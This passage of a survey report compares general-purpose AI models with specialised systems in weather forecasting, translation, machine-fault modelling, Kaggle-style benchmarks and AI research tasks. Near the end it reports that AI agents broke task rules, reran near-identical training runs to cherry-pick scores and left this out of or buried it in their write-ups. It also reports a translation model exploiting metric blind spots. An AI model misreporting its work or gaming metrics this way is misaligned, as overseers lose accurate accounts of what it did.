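| Air pollution | Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS) | 5 days | 74% |
| Ocean waves | ECMWF's wave model | 10 days | 86% |
| Tropical cyclone tracks | official forecasts from seven centres | 5 days | 100% |
| High-resolution weather | HRES | 10 days | 92% |

Each target is a combination such as one pollutant at one height and lead time, so these percentages don't show how large the wins were. CAMS was better than Aurora at predicting ozone in the very high atmosphere and pollution near the ground 12 hours ahead. For cyclones in the North Atlantic and East Pacific, Aurora's track errors were 6% lower than those of the official forecasts after one day and 20–25% lower after two to five days.

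The most direct evidence that broad training helped comes from a comparison with the same kind of network trained from scratch on each task. The pretrained version did 54% better on average for air pollution and 25% better for high-resolution weather. Both tasks had only a few years of good data, so learning about the atmosphere from other data could help a lot. Each fine-tuning project took a small team four to eight weeks, while a typical physical model takes years to develop.

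These results show that one pretrained model can be the basis for several good forecasters. Most of the models Aurora was compared with were physical simulations, so the results don't establish that it beats a learned model designed for a single task. ECMWF's AIFS has since done well on waves too. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports errors in wave height about 10% below those of ECMWF's physical wave model, which gives roughly an extra day of warning.

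### What language-model agents do

This generality does not extend to chatbots. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, August 2026), a survey, found that no language-model agent matches GraphCast, GenCast, Aurora and similar systems in numerical prediction. The survey based this conclusion on published literature, not a new head-to-head test. It is plausible because a 10-day GraphCast forecast contains more than nine billion numbers, far too many to write out as text.

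Agents can instead call a specialised model and work with its output. Xu and colleagues describe agents that interpret warnings and help coordinate the response to extreme weather. They recommend holding the numerical forecast fixed when testing such agents, so that evaluators don't mistake better communication for a more accurate forecast.

*Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent in this way. The agent writes forecast discussions, the reports in which meteorologists explain how the weather will develop over the next few days, which hazards matter and how confident they are. It writes Python code to look up current conditions, request a forecast, compare it with the usual climate, draw maps and track storms. It can inspect the maps before writing the report.

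The forecasting tool in this study was an "oracle" that returned the weather that actually followed, taken from ERA5, so the agent had no forecasting to do. In real use, a physical or learned model would replace the oracle, and that model's errors would carry over into the report.

Yu and colleagues trained two general-purpose models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B, by reinforcement learning. The models first practised on questions with checkable answers, such as where the highest temperature in a region would occur. They then wrote full reports, which a judge model compared with the US National Weather Service's discussions for the same dates. The judge gave marks for overall quality and for factual claims that agreed with the official discussion. A model that had not looked at both current and forecast data received a penalty instead of these marks.

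This training raised the larger model's average score by 13%, putting it 2.7% above GPT-5.6-Luna and 6.7% above Kimi-K3, neither of which had this training. The lead over GPT-5.6-Luna is too small to mean much. When three meteorologists labelled 100 claims as supported, refuted or neither, each pair agreed on only 46% to 57% of them. The training judge agreed with the majority label on 63% of the claims.

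The official reports are also an imperfect standard for grading the agent, because the forecasters who wrote them had to predict the weather, whereas the agent could see what happened. The agent could therefore lose marks for correctly describing a storm that the forecasters had missed.

### Record-breaking weather

A forecasting system can be better on average and still fail when people most need it. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on heat, cold and wind that broke the local record for the month, using records from 1979–2017, roughly the period of the models' training data. In 2020 there were 162,751 record-breaking heat readings, counting each grid point and time separately.

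GraphCast and another learned model, FuXi, beat HRES on temperature overall at most lead times. For record-breaking weather, HRES beat both of them, and Pangu-Weather too, at nearly all lead times. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors also grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit.

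Zhang and colleagues think this happens because the models learn only from past weather. If a town has never been hotter than 40°C in the training data, a network has no examples of how 43°C develops there. A physical simulation doesn't have this limit because the same laws apply at 43°C as at 35°C. A learned model may still be able to use examples from other places. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because its training data included similar weather systems elsewhere.

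*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. The learned models in Zhang and colleagues' test estimate the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES gives one physically possible outcome. In the earlier example, an average of 39°C misses a 40°C record even if the model has correctly learned that 42°C is as likely as 36°C. Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles on data from 2022.

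| Record heat in 2022 | Improvement in Brier score over the IFS ensemble, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| IFS ensemble, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast, operational version | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The corrected IFS missed about as few records as the learned models, so much of their advantage over the raw IFS on that measure came from avoiding its known biases. The learned models kept a clear lead on the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't. WeatherNext 2 is a newer Google DeepMind model.

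The results also depend on what counts as the true temperature. The main test used the IFS analysis. When ERA5 was used instead, the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for records 72 hours ahead, but the learned models did better at 84 hours. Only about half of the records in ERA5 also appear in the IFS analysis. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models did better by 7–10% at 72 hours and 16–19% at 84 hours, although about half of the station records were hotter than any forecast in the learned models' ensembles.

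Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply by shifting GraphCast's forecasts up and down to compensate for muted extremes. HRES still gave a better balance between missed records and false alarms. But *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converted each model's single forecasts into probabilities and found that GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds.

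The evidence suggests that forecasters shouldn't take a single GraphCast-style forecast at face value when record-breaking weather is possible. For heat, the learned ensembles now look at least as good as the physics-based one. Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature, and only for one year, so it is still unclear whether the same holds for record wind and rain.

Better training data fixed a similar weakness in forecasts of tropical cyclones. Earlier learned models underestimated the strongest winds because their coarse grids smoothed them out. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained WeatherNext Cyclones on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 observed storms. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's average error in a storm's position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the IFS ensemble.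 It also predicted wind strength better than HAFS, a US physical model built for hurricanes.

The US National Hurricane Center began using these forecasts in 2025, alongside its other models. At long lead times, the centre's usual blend of models still predicted wind strength better than WeatherNext Cyclones. Adding the new model to that blend reduced the error by another 6% on average.

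## Machine translation

Translation suits language models much better than weather forecasting does, because both the input and the output are text. It also has an unusually good test in the yearly contest run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where general-purpose models and dedicated translation systems translate the same new texts and people rate the results.

### How the contest works

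*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. Participating teams entered 36 of them, and the organisers added 20 language models, three online services and one older translation model. People rated translations for 16 language pairs, each in one direction, such as English to Icelandic. To limit the risk that systems had been trained on the test texts, the organisers used recent ones, including opinion pieces from February 2025 and social media posts from March and April 2025.

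The raters were professional translators, linguists and other bilingual speakers. For 14 of the pairs they used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which a rater highlights each error in a passage, marks it as minor or major, and then scores the passage from 0 to 100. For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese they used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which the rater also names the type of each error and a formula converts the errors into a penalty.

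Small differences between average scores can be due to chance, so the organisers group systems into clusters. They compare each pair of systems passage by passage and test whether the differences consistently favour one system. Systems with no statistically significant difference between them get overlapping ranges of ranks, and a cluster ends where no range extends into the next group. For English to Italian, the top cluster contains four systems that averaged between 78.7 and 79.4 and shared ranks 1 to 4, while the next system averaged 75.5.

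### Results from 2023 to 2026

The organisers titled their 2023 report *LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet* and their 2024 report *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*. By 2025, general-purpose models were ahead in most language pairs. Excluding the human translations that the raters also scored, the top cluster included at least one general-purpose model in 15 of the 16 pairs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14.

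| Top cluster in 2025, without human translations | Language pairs |
|---|---|
| One general-purpose model alone | English to Bhojpuri, Czech, Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Maasai, Russian and Serbian; Czech to German; Japanese to Chinese |
| General-purpose and dedicated systems | English to Italian, Japanese, Korean and Ukrainian; Czech to Ukrainian |
| One dedicated system alone | English to Chinese |

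The competitive dedicated systems were Shy-hunyuan-MT, Algharb, Wenyiil and GemTrans. All four are general-purpose language models fine-tuned for translation, with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. Algharb won English to Chinese with 88.4 points, against 86.9 for the best general-purpose model, Claude 4.

Older kinds of translation system did worse. NLLB, a translation model from Meta, scored 24.1 for Icelandic, while Gemini scored 77.6. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below large language models on every task, but this is true only of the best language models. For Serbian, an online service that the organisers kept anonymous scored 90.6, slightly ahead of Claude 4 and well ahead of DeepSeek-V3 (78.7).

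Human translations beat Gemini in only five of the 15 pairs that included them, but this may partly reflect how people rated the translations. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professionals re-rated entries from the 2020 contest with MQM. Human translations then came first by a large margin, and the new ratings agreed poorly with the contest's own. In 2025, human translations were in the top cluster for both pairs rated with MQM and only four of the 13 others, but two pairs are too few to show that the rating method made the difference.

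The 2026 contest covered 23 language pairs and was harder in that each text came with instructions, such as to use a formal tone or a given glossary. WMT26 (2026) counted ignoring them as an error. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the results for 16 pairs from the published ratings and reports average scores rather than clusters. Translations that people wrote from scratch came first, although only six of the pairs had any human version.

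Kanojia and colleagues list the six strongest machine entries as Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen and UvA-MT. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes Wayfinder and Lumen as general-purpose too. In 2025, UvA-MT, from the University of Amsterdam, was a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter model, and its best result was a shared place between fifth and tenth. For 2026 the team switched to a scaffold in which language models write a series of candidate translations, then compare them two at a time and vote for the best (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026, *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*).

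Small translation models also seem to have done poorly in the 2026 ratings. Kanojia and colleagues entered a system in which seven models translated each document and a selection procedure based mainly on an automatic metric picked one version. When the procedure picked Gemini or GPT-5.5, the entry scored within about two points of the six strongest systems. It scored 14 to 17 points below those systems on the same passages when the procedure picked an open model, usually one built for translation, such as Google's TranslateGemma or Tencent's HY-MT1.5.

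This comparison puts the dedicated models at a disadvantage, though. TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5 received only their standard prompts, without the contest's instructions, so they lost points for not following instructions they were never given. The metric may also have tended to select their translations precisely when it overrated them.

### Learning with and without paired sentences

A conventional translation model learns from sentences paired with their translations. The pairs come from sources such as European Parliament proceedings, United Nations documents and film subtitles. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the source sentence into lists of numbers. Another part, the decoder, uses these to write the translation one piece at a time.

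Suppose one training pair is "The cat is sleeping" and "Die Katze schläft". The decoder receives the English sentence and the words "Die Katze", and predicts the next word. If it gives "schläft" a probability of 0.2, the training error is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. At a probability of 0.8, the error would be 0.22. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this error over millions of pairs.

An English-to-German model that learns from paired translations can't train directly on a German novel that nobody has translated. Developers can still make some use of the novel through back-translation, in which a German-to-English model turns it into rough English. The English-to-German model then trains on these artificial pairs, with the rough English as input and the real German as the text to produce.

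A language model can learn from the novel directly, since it only has to predict the next piece of the same text. "Katze" and "cat" appear in similar contexts, and the web also contains some translations by chance, such as bilingual menus and language lessons. These two sources of evidence seem to be enough for a large model to connect German and English. Later training to follow instructions makes it easy for users to request a translation.

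A language model therefore needs plenty of text in each language but few translated pairs. If this account is right, language models should have their biggest advantage over specialised systems in languages with a fair amount of text but few translations. Both kinds of system should do badly in languages with hardly any text.

### Languages with little text online

The 2025 results fit this fairly well. The scores below are comparable only within a row, because each language had its own raters.

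| English to | Human | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 | Best fine-tuned small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | 86.9 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 53.0 | 72.6 (Wenyiil) |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 47.8 | 63.2 (Shy-hunyuan-MT) |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 83.2 | 91.1 (Algharb) |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 4.8 (Shy-hunyuan-MT) |

For Chinese, which has a huge amount of text, a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model could beat everything else. For Icelandic and Estonian, Gemini clearly beat the fine-tuned models. But being general-purpose isn't enough to do well, since Claude 4 did much worse than Gemini, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, scored only 10.5 for Icelandic. The amount of Icelandic in the training data and the size of the model probably both matter. A good scaffold may also help, since Erlendur, an entry built around the older Claude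 3.5 Sonnet, scored 68.3.

Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, has less text online than its number of speakers would suggest. It is closely related to Hindi and uses the same script, which probably lets a model apply much of what it has learned from Hindi. COILD-BHO, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for Bhojpuri, scored 68.7, far below Gemini and also below NLLB (75.6).

Gemini's first place for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, is very weak evidence that it translates the language well. Even the human translation scored under 10, and the four raters barely agreed (a correlation of 0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Systems often wrote Swahili, which belongs to a different language family, instead of Maasai.

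Developers of small models can close some of the gap by adding languages. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a November report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, describes translation models that cover 102 languages, up from 38 in the previous version. On 64 less common languages paired with English, the largest model's score rose from 67.8 to 92.7, close to the 93.8 of OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. However, these scores came from AI judges, which Kocmi and colleagues had declined to use for Bhojpuri and Maasai because nobody had established that they were reliable for those languages. Tencent's test on the WMT26 texts also left out Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi, three of the contest's smallest languages.

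### Hunyuan and the automatic metrics

Human rating is slow, so developers mostly rely on automatic metrics. Some, such as xCOMET, are neural networks trained on past human ratings to predict how a person would rate a new translation. Others, such as GEMBA, prompt a language model to rate the translation. In 2025 the WMT organisers combined several metrics of both kinds into a preliminary ranking. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, they instead measured overlap with a human translation.

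Tencent's 7-billion-parameter entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in that ranking in 15 of the 16 language pairs, but human raters put it in the top cluster of machine systems in only three.

| English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT's rank by metrics | Its rank by human raters (human translation included) |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1 | 1–3 |
| Chinese | 1 | 2–4 |
| Estonian | 1 | 5–6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 |
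| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 |

Kocmi and colleagues suspect that this happened because Tencent had trained the model on nearly the same metrics. Tencent used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model writes several translations of a text, a metric scores them, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The metrics were a larger version of xCOMET and a version of GEMBA with a different judge. Such training improves the translations where the metrics match human judgements, but the model also learns to exploit the metrics' blind spots, and a ranking based on similar metrics has the same blind spots.

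When translating into Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the dialect. Metrics that don't check the target language can easily miss this error, but human raters gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2 points out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1.

A developer can also tune a system to a metric without any training, by generating many translations and submitting the one that scores best. When Kanojia and colleagues tried this with two common metrics, 154 of the 3,277 chosen documents appeared to be in the wrong language. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 54 were not, and nearly all of those were in fluent Russian. The problem disappeared when points were subtracted from translations that a language detector identified as being in the wrong language.

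The metrics exaggerated how good Shy-hunyuan-MT was, but it was still a strong system. Human raters scored it higher than GPT-4.1 in six of the 15 language pairs where they scored both. Among systems with published weights and no more than 20 billion parameters, it was the best entry in ten pairs.

Large language models now judge translation quality better than the older metrics do. In WMT26's comparison with human ratings, which *Hy-MT3* reproduces, Gemini 3.6 Flash had an average agreement of 0.830 and xCOMET 0.681. Even chrF, which only counts the strings of letters a translation shares with a human one, did better than xCOMET, at 0.746.

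But the newer judges have their own biases. FACET, an automatic judge based on a language model, ranked translations that people had written from scratch 13.3 on average, although human raters put them first. It ranked machine translations that people had corrected 1.3 on average. One explanation the FACET paper considers is that such judges prefer translations that stay close to the structure of the source. The human ratings make this more plausible.

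The choice of judge also affects how Tencent's newest models compare with general-purpose ones. On the WMT26 texts, Gemini 4 Argon scores higher than the largest Hy-MT3 model under Tencent's own rating method, by 87.1 to 85.6. The Hy-MT3 model scores higher under GEMBA with an OpenAI model as the judge, by 81.1 to 79.2. Human ratings of both would be needed to say which is better.

### Cost per million words

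Kocmi and colleagues published what they paid, or would have paid at market prices, to translate the 2025 test texts with each language model. The texts came to roughly 1.1 to 1.4 million words, counting each text once per target language. The cost works out at about $200 per million words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, $50 for Claude 4, $25 for GPT-4.1 and $5 for DeepSeek-V3. Gemini cost more partly because it reasoned before translating, which made its output nearly five times as long as GPT-4.1's.

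Shy-hunyuan-MT isn't on the price list, but general-purpose models of about its size cost between $0.70 and $5.50 for the whole test. A company that translates millions of words a day into Korean or Czech might reasonably choose the small model, since raters rated it level with Gemini for Korean and just behind for Czech. For Icelandic, it was 14 points behind Gemini.

The closest measure of speed is the amount of computation. The largest Hy-MT3 model uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, and Tencent reports that it outscored models that needed more than 30 times as much computation, though these scores also came from AI judges.

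## General-purpose agents that build specialised models

In most of the comparisons so far, the general-purpose model did the task itself, by writing the proof or the translation. An agent can also write and train a specialised model that makes the predictions, whereas the weather agents call a forecasting model that somebody else built. An agent that builds models competes with the people and software that normally build them.

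### The machine-fault study

Chen and colleagues' November 2026 study of machine maintenance is the most direct test of this approach. Its 24 public datasets cover four kinds of task: identifying a fault, estimating how long a machine will last, tracking gradual wear, and detecting or predicting failures. The machines include bearings, battery cells, jet engines, oil wells, trucks and hard disks. The researchers held out whole machines for testing, except in three datasets, where they held out whole operating conditions. They split some datasets in several ways, which gave 58 tests.

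For each test, an agent received a description of the task, the scoring metric and labelled records from other machines of the same kind. It wrote code to extract useful quantities from the records, trained candidate models and compared them on records from machines it had set aside. An evaluator would check whether the finished program ran but would not report its accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent, used an average of 32 minutes of active time and 2.8 million tokens per run.

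One of Astra's programs estimates the wear on a milling cutter from its vibrations. It takes the middle 60% of each recording, measures the strength of the vibration in three ways, and adds up powers of these measurements over all the cuts so far. A second input, 1 − exp(−cut number/scale), represents the running-in of a new tool. Five ridge regressions (weighted sums with a penalty that keeps the weights small) estimate the wear from these inputs, and the program averages their estimates. It never lets the estimate fall, because a worn cutter does not recover. The techniques are all standard, but their combination is specific to this kind of tool.

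The score is the percentage of a simple baseline's error that a program removes. If the baseline is off by 20 cycles on average and the program by 12, the score is 40. A program that does worse than the baseline or fails to run scores zero.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 36.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.8 |
| AutoGluon or FLAML, with generic signal features | 18.7 |
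| Gemma 4, run locally | 16.5 |
| Qwen3.6, run locally | 14.3 |
| FLAML | 13.5 |
| MOMENT, fine-tuned | 12.5 |
| AutoGluon | 11.6 |
| Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 11.2 |

Like AutoGluon, FLAML is an automated machine-learning package that searches a fixed set of models and settings. MOMENT and Chronos-2 are domain foundation models for time series.

Shortened recordings and a limit on training rows put the automated packages at a disadvantage, and they scored zero on one dataset because nobody ran them on it. Even without that dataset, the best package scored only 19.5, compared with 43.6 for Astra. A richer library of signal features raised FLAML to 28 on seven datasets, where Astra scored 57.

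Astra was less reliable than its average suggests. In 8.6% of the tests its program did worse than the baseline. When the researchers let such programs score as low as −100 instead of zero, Astra fell to 33.8, behind Kimi K3 at 37.7, although the difference was within the noise.

### The comparison with published methods

Chen and colleagues also selected 20 papers on four of the datasets, mostly by citation count. Astra read each paper and implemented its method within the same two-hour limit. The five papers on the Paderborn bearings each needed three implementations, making 30 in total. Only 6 of the 30 beat Astra's own design.

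| Dataset | Average of five published methods | Best published method | Astra's design | Implementations that beat Astra's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engines (C-MAPSS) | 16.9 | 23.4 | 44.7 | 0 of 5 |
| Jet engines (N-CMAPSS) | 31.8 | 48.3 | 38.1 | 2 of 5 |
| Bearings (Paderborn) | 26.9 | 43.1 | 60.4 | 1 of 15 |
| Chemical process (Tennessee Eastman) | 30.4 | 47.5 | 30.1 | 3 of 5 |

The total of 6 wins in 30 makes the published methods look weaker than they were, because half the comparisons used the Paderborn bearings, where published methods won only 1 of 15. On the other three datasets, they won 5 of 15. The best published method clearly beat Astra on two of the four datasets, but an engineer would not know in advance which paper to follow, and the worst published methods on those two datasets scored 0 and 9.3.

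Astra implemented the methods it was competing against, which may seem unfair. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, rated all 30 implementations as faithful, but it was the only judge. In a better check, Astra tried to reproduce the published results under the papers' own rules, with four hours per attempt. It succeeded in 8 of 14 attempts, including 6 of 8 on C-MAPSS, but failed all 3 on Paderborn.

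The Paderborn results are the least certain. Methods with published accuracies of 99.7% to 99.9% reached only 58% to 67% when tested on bearings absent from the training data. The implementations may have been poor, or the original tests may have been easier than the papers' descriptions suggest. The researchers could not obtain the original data splits to find out.

The published methods were also designed for a somewhat different task. The C-MAPSS papers use the usual cap of 125 cycles on remaining life, while this study required the true remaining life. Astra could design its method for that requirement, and the researchers who wrote the papers would probably have changed theirs too if they had had the same data and instructions. The comparison is good evidence that a design made for the data at hand usually beats one copied from a paper, but weaker evidence that Astra is a better modeller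 than those researchers.

### Where the agents' advantage came from

To separate design from programming skill, Chen and colleagues had Astra summarise each finished program as a plan of about 500 words, without code. A different agent then implemented the plan. With Luna's plans, Astra's average fell from 44.2 to 31.5, close to Luna's own 31.0. With Astra's plans, Luna rose to 36.8. Design therefore explained much of the gap between them, though Luna could not carry out all of Astra's designs equally well.

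The agents also wrote plans from the documentation, without seeing any measurements. Using these plans, Astra scored 29.5 with its own and 28.0 with Luna's. The two agents seem to have had similar background knowledge about machines, and Astra's advantage came from what it learned by trying things on the data.

Models built this way can also rely on accidental patterns in the data. In a dataset of air-handling units from buildings, faults were introduced in every unit on the same schedule, so the time of a reading was enough to predict a fault. Most of the leading agents used this pattern. When the researchers shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, scores of up to 86 fell to about 18 or less. Testing on units left out of the training data did not reveal the problem, because those units followed the same schedule.

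### Results on MLE-bench

MLE-bench is the best-known test of how well agents build models. OpenAI made it from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. *MLEvolve* (2026) reports that an experienced engineer could solve 22 of the tasks in under two hours each, while 15 would take more than ten hours each. An agent earns a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. In competitions with 1,000 or more teams, bronze requires a score in the top 10%.

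*MLE-Bench* (Chan et al., 2025) found that the best early system won medals in 16.9% of its competitions. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng et al., November 2026) reported 70.7% within the standard 24 hours and 76.0% within 48. Its scaffold makes the agent list what is limiting its results, then test one possible remedy at a time.

| System | Main language model | Time limit | Competitions with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|
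| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 hours | 16.9% |
| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 hours | 29.3% |
| MARS | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 hours | 56.0% |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 hours | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24 hours | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48 hours | 76.0% |

The systems used different hardware, and the Pro² Agent figures come from one run at each time limit, so small differences mean little.

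Two higher figures are harder to accept. Disarray reached 77.78% in February 2026, but the official *MLE-Bench* leaderboard marks it as having a known leak. Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *Praxist*, reported 80.0% in August. After excluding attempts that failed an integrity check, they kept the one with the best official grade for each competition, whereas a Kaggle contestant has to choose a final entry without seeing its final score.

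The *Praxist* paper is more useful for its cost figures. Its system spent $3,054 on language models across all 75 competitions, or about $41 per competition. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, won medals in 73.3% of the competitions with Claude Opus 4.8 and cost $38,370, or about $512 per competition. Costs in other papers may not be comparable. *ScienceFlow* (2026), for example, counts a run's costs only until it wins its first medal.

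Medal rates are also a crude measure. *MLE-World* (2026) points out that an agent scoring 0.99996 in one competition would get no medal, because 150 teams had a perfect score of 1.0. The comparison with people is imperfect too, because Kaggle winners often publish their methods and today's agents can use pretrained models that did not exist when the human teams competed.

### Inventing a training method

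An agent can do well on all of these tests by choosing and combining known techniques. PostTrainBench applies the same kind of test to language models. An agent has to train a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to do well on one benchmark. *Pro² Agent* reports that models trained by Claude Fable 5 averaged 41.8, compared with 51.1 for the versions that the base models' developers had trained for general use. However, the models trained by GPT-5.6 Sol beat the developers' versions at calling software functions, by 94.4 to 85.0. The agents had far less computation than a developer would, but they had the easier job of specialising each model for a single test.

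Inventing a training method is a different problem from applying existing ones. An agent that builds a wear predictor can choose from many known methods, and the validation score soon shows whether it chose well. When an agent invents a method, testing one idea can require an expensive training run, and a small gain may be due to chance. The new method should also work on datasets other than the one used to develop it.

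Epoch AI tested this ability in October 2026 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI processor) and a strong existing training method to improve on. The benchmark for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had internet access or had seen the SDPO paper.

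On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training considerably, and some of its apparent gain came from breaking the task's rules. After correcting for both, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, and this remaining gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, according to Owen and Bye.

Both agents inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best ones. If a method has no effect but its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left them out.

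Newer models did better, but mainly by recalling an existing solution. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which was probably in its training data. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several poor results. No model matched the original score, even when given the paper's text, so the agents also had difficulty carrying out a new idea.

The test covers only one technique, and Epoch AI chose one that had worked. Many human researchers also spend months on training methods that fail, so an agent that doesn't match SDPO isn't necessarily worse than the average researcher. But a second test had a similar result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computation to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made little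 progress on the questions.

The boundary between assembling and inventing is blurry. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that improved a piece of low-level code for AlphaFold so that it ran over 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who had set the task judged its strategy similar to that of the best people, "but executed better". The essay contrasts this with Muon, a human-made training algorithm that cut the time to train a small language model by 21%. Executing a known strategy better can be as valuable as a new idea, and current agents have a better record at this than at producing new ideas.

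### General models and general modellers

Chen and colleagues describe their result as generality moving from the model to the modeller. A general modeller builds a new model for each task instead of using one set of weights for many tasks, as a general model does. The milling-cutter program needs one ordinary processor, 256 MB of memory and about 0.1 seconds per cut, and it would keep working if Astra were no longer available.

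The specialised method therefore still makes the predictions, and the general-purpose system designs it. In that role, the system competes more with automated machine-learning software and human modellers than with gradient-boosted trees or TabPFN, which it can use as components.

The agent needs access to the data to do this job well, but some factories can't let their data leave the site, and the models small enough to run there are still poor substitutes. Qwen3.6, one such model, failed to deliver a working program in 17 of its 58 main tests. It did worse with Astra's plans, delivering a working program in 32% of runs, compared with 57% without a plan. Even the strongest agent had labelled records from similar machines in every test, and such records may not exist for a new type of machine.

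## Why specialised methods lose some tasks and keep others

General-purpose models outperform specialised methods on olympiad problems and most translation, but not on weather forecasting or predicting which patients will return to hospital. The table compares these cases on features that might explain the difference.

| Task | Form of the data | Public? | Can a computer check the answers? | Who leads | Does the leading specialised system contain a general-purpose model? |
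|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest programming | text and code | yes | yes | general-purpose models | yes |
| Olympiad mathematics | text | yes | only proofs in Lean | general-purpose models | partly |
| Doctors' questions | text | mostly | no | disputed | yes |
| Translation | text | mostly | only roughly | general-purpose models, in most language pairs | yes |
| Predictions from hospital notes | text | no | yes, once the outcome is known | specialised models | no |
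| Predictions from tables | numbers and categories | often not | yes, once the outcome is known | boosted trees and domain foundation models | no |
| Weather | grids of numbers | mostly | yes, within days | physical and learned weather models | no |
| Building models of machines | sensor recordings | yes in the tests, often not in factories | yes | general-purpose agents, on average | no |

The form of the data and whether it is public best predict which method leads. General-purpose models lead on public text but lose on numbers and private text. It is unclear which leads on doctors' questions, since Feng and colleagues found a preference for OpenEvidence and the *Nature Medicine* study found the opposite. In the last row, a general-purpose agent leads on numerical data, but it does so by writing a specialised program.

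Whether a task can be checked automatically is a poor guide to whether specialised methods lose it. Weather forecasting is one of the easiest tasks to check, yet language models are far behind the leading systems. A reliable check lets developers train a general-purpose model by trial and error, as OpenAI did with o3, but the builders of specialised systems can use the same check.

The best specialised system never has a clear lead in the rows where it contains a general-purpose model. One likely reason is that such a system starts to fall behind as soon as a better base model comes out. *BRIDGE* (2025), a test of language models on real clinical text, found that most medical models did worse than their general-purpose counterparts. It attributes this partly to outdated base models and partly to training on journal articles instead of patient records. MedGemma-27B was one of the exceptions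 and did fairly well for its size.

The features overlap, and eight cases are too few to prove any of this. For example, no general-purpose model leads in a row with private text, but only one row has private text.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge throughout the history of AI. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. General methods later overtook knowledge-based ones in Go and computer vision too.

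Sutton argues that researchers plan as if the available computation were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project. The built-in knowledge can then make the system more complicated and less able to benefit from the extra computation.

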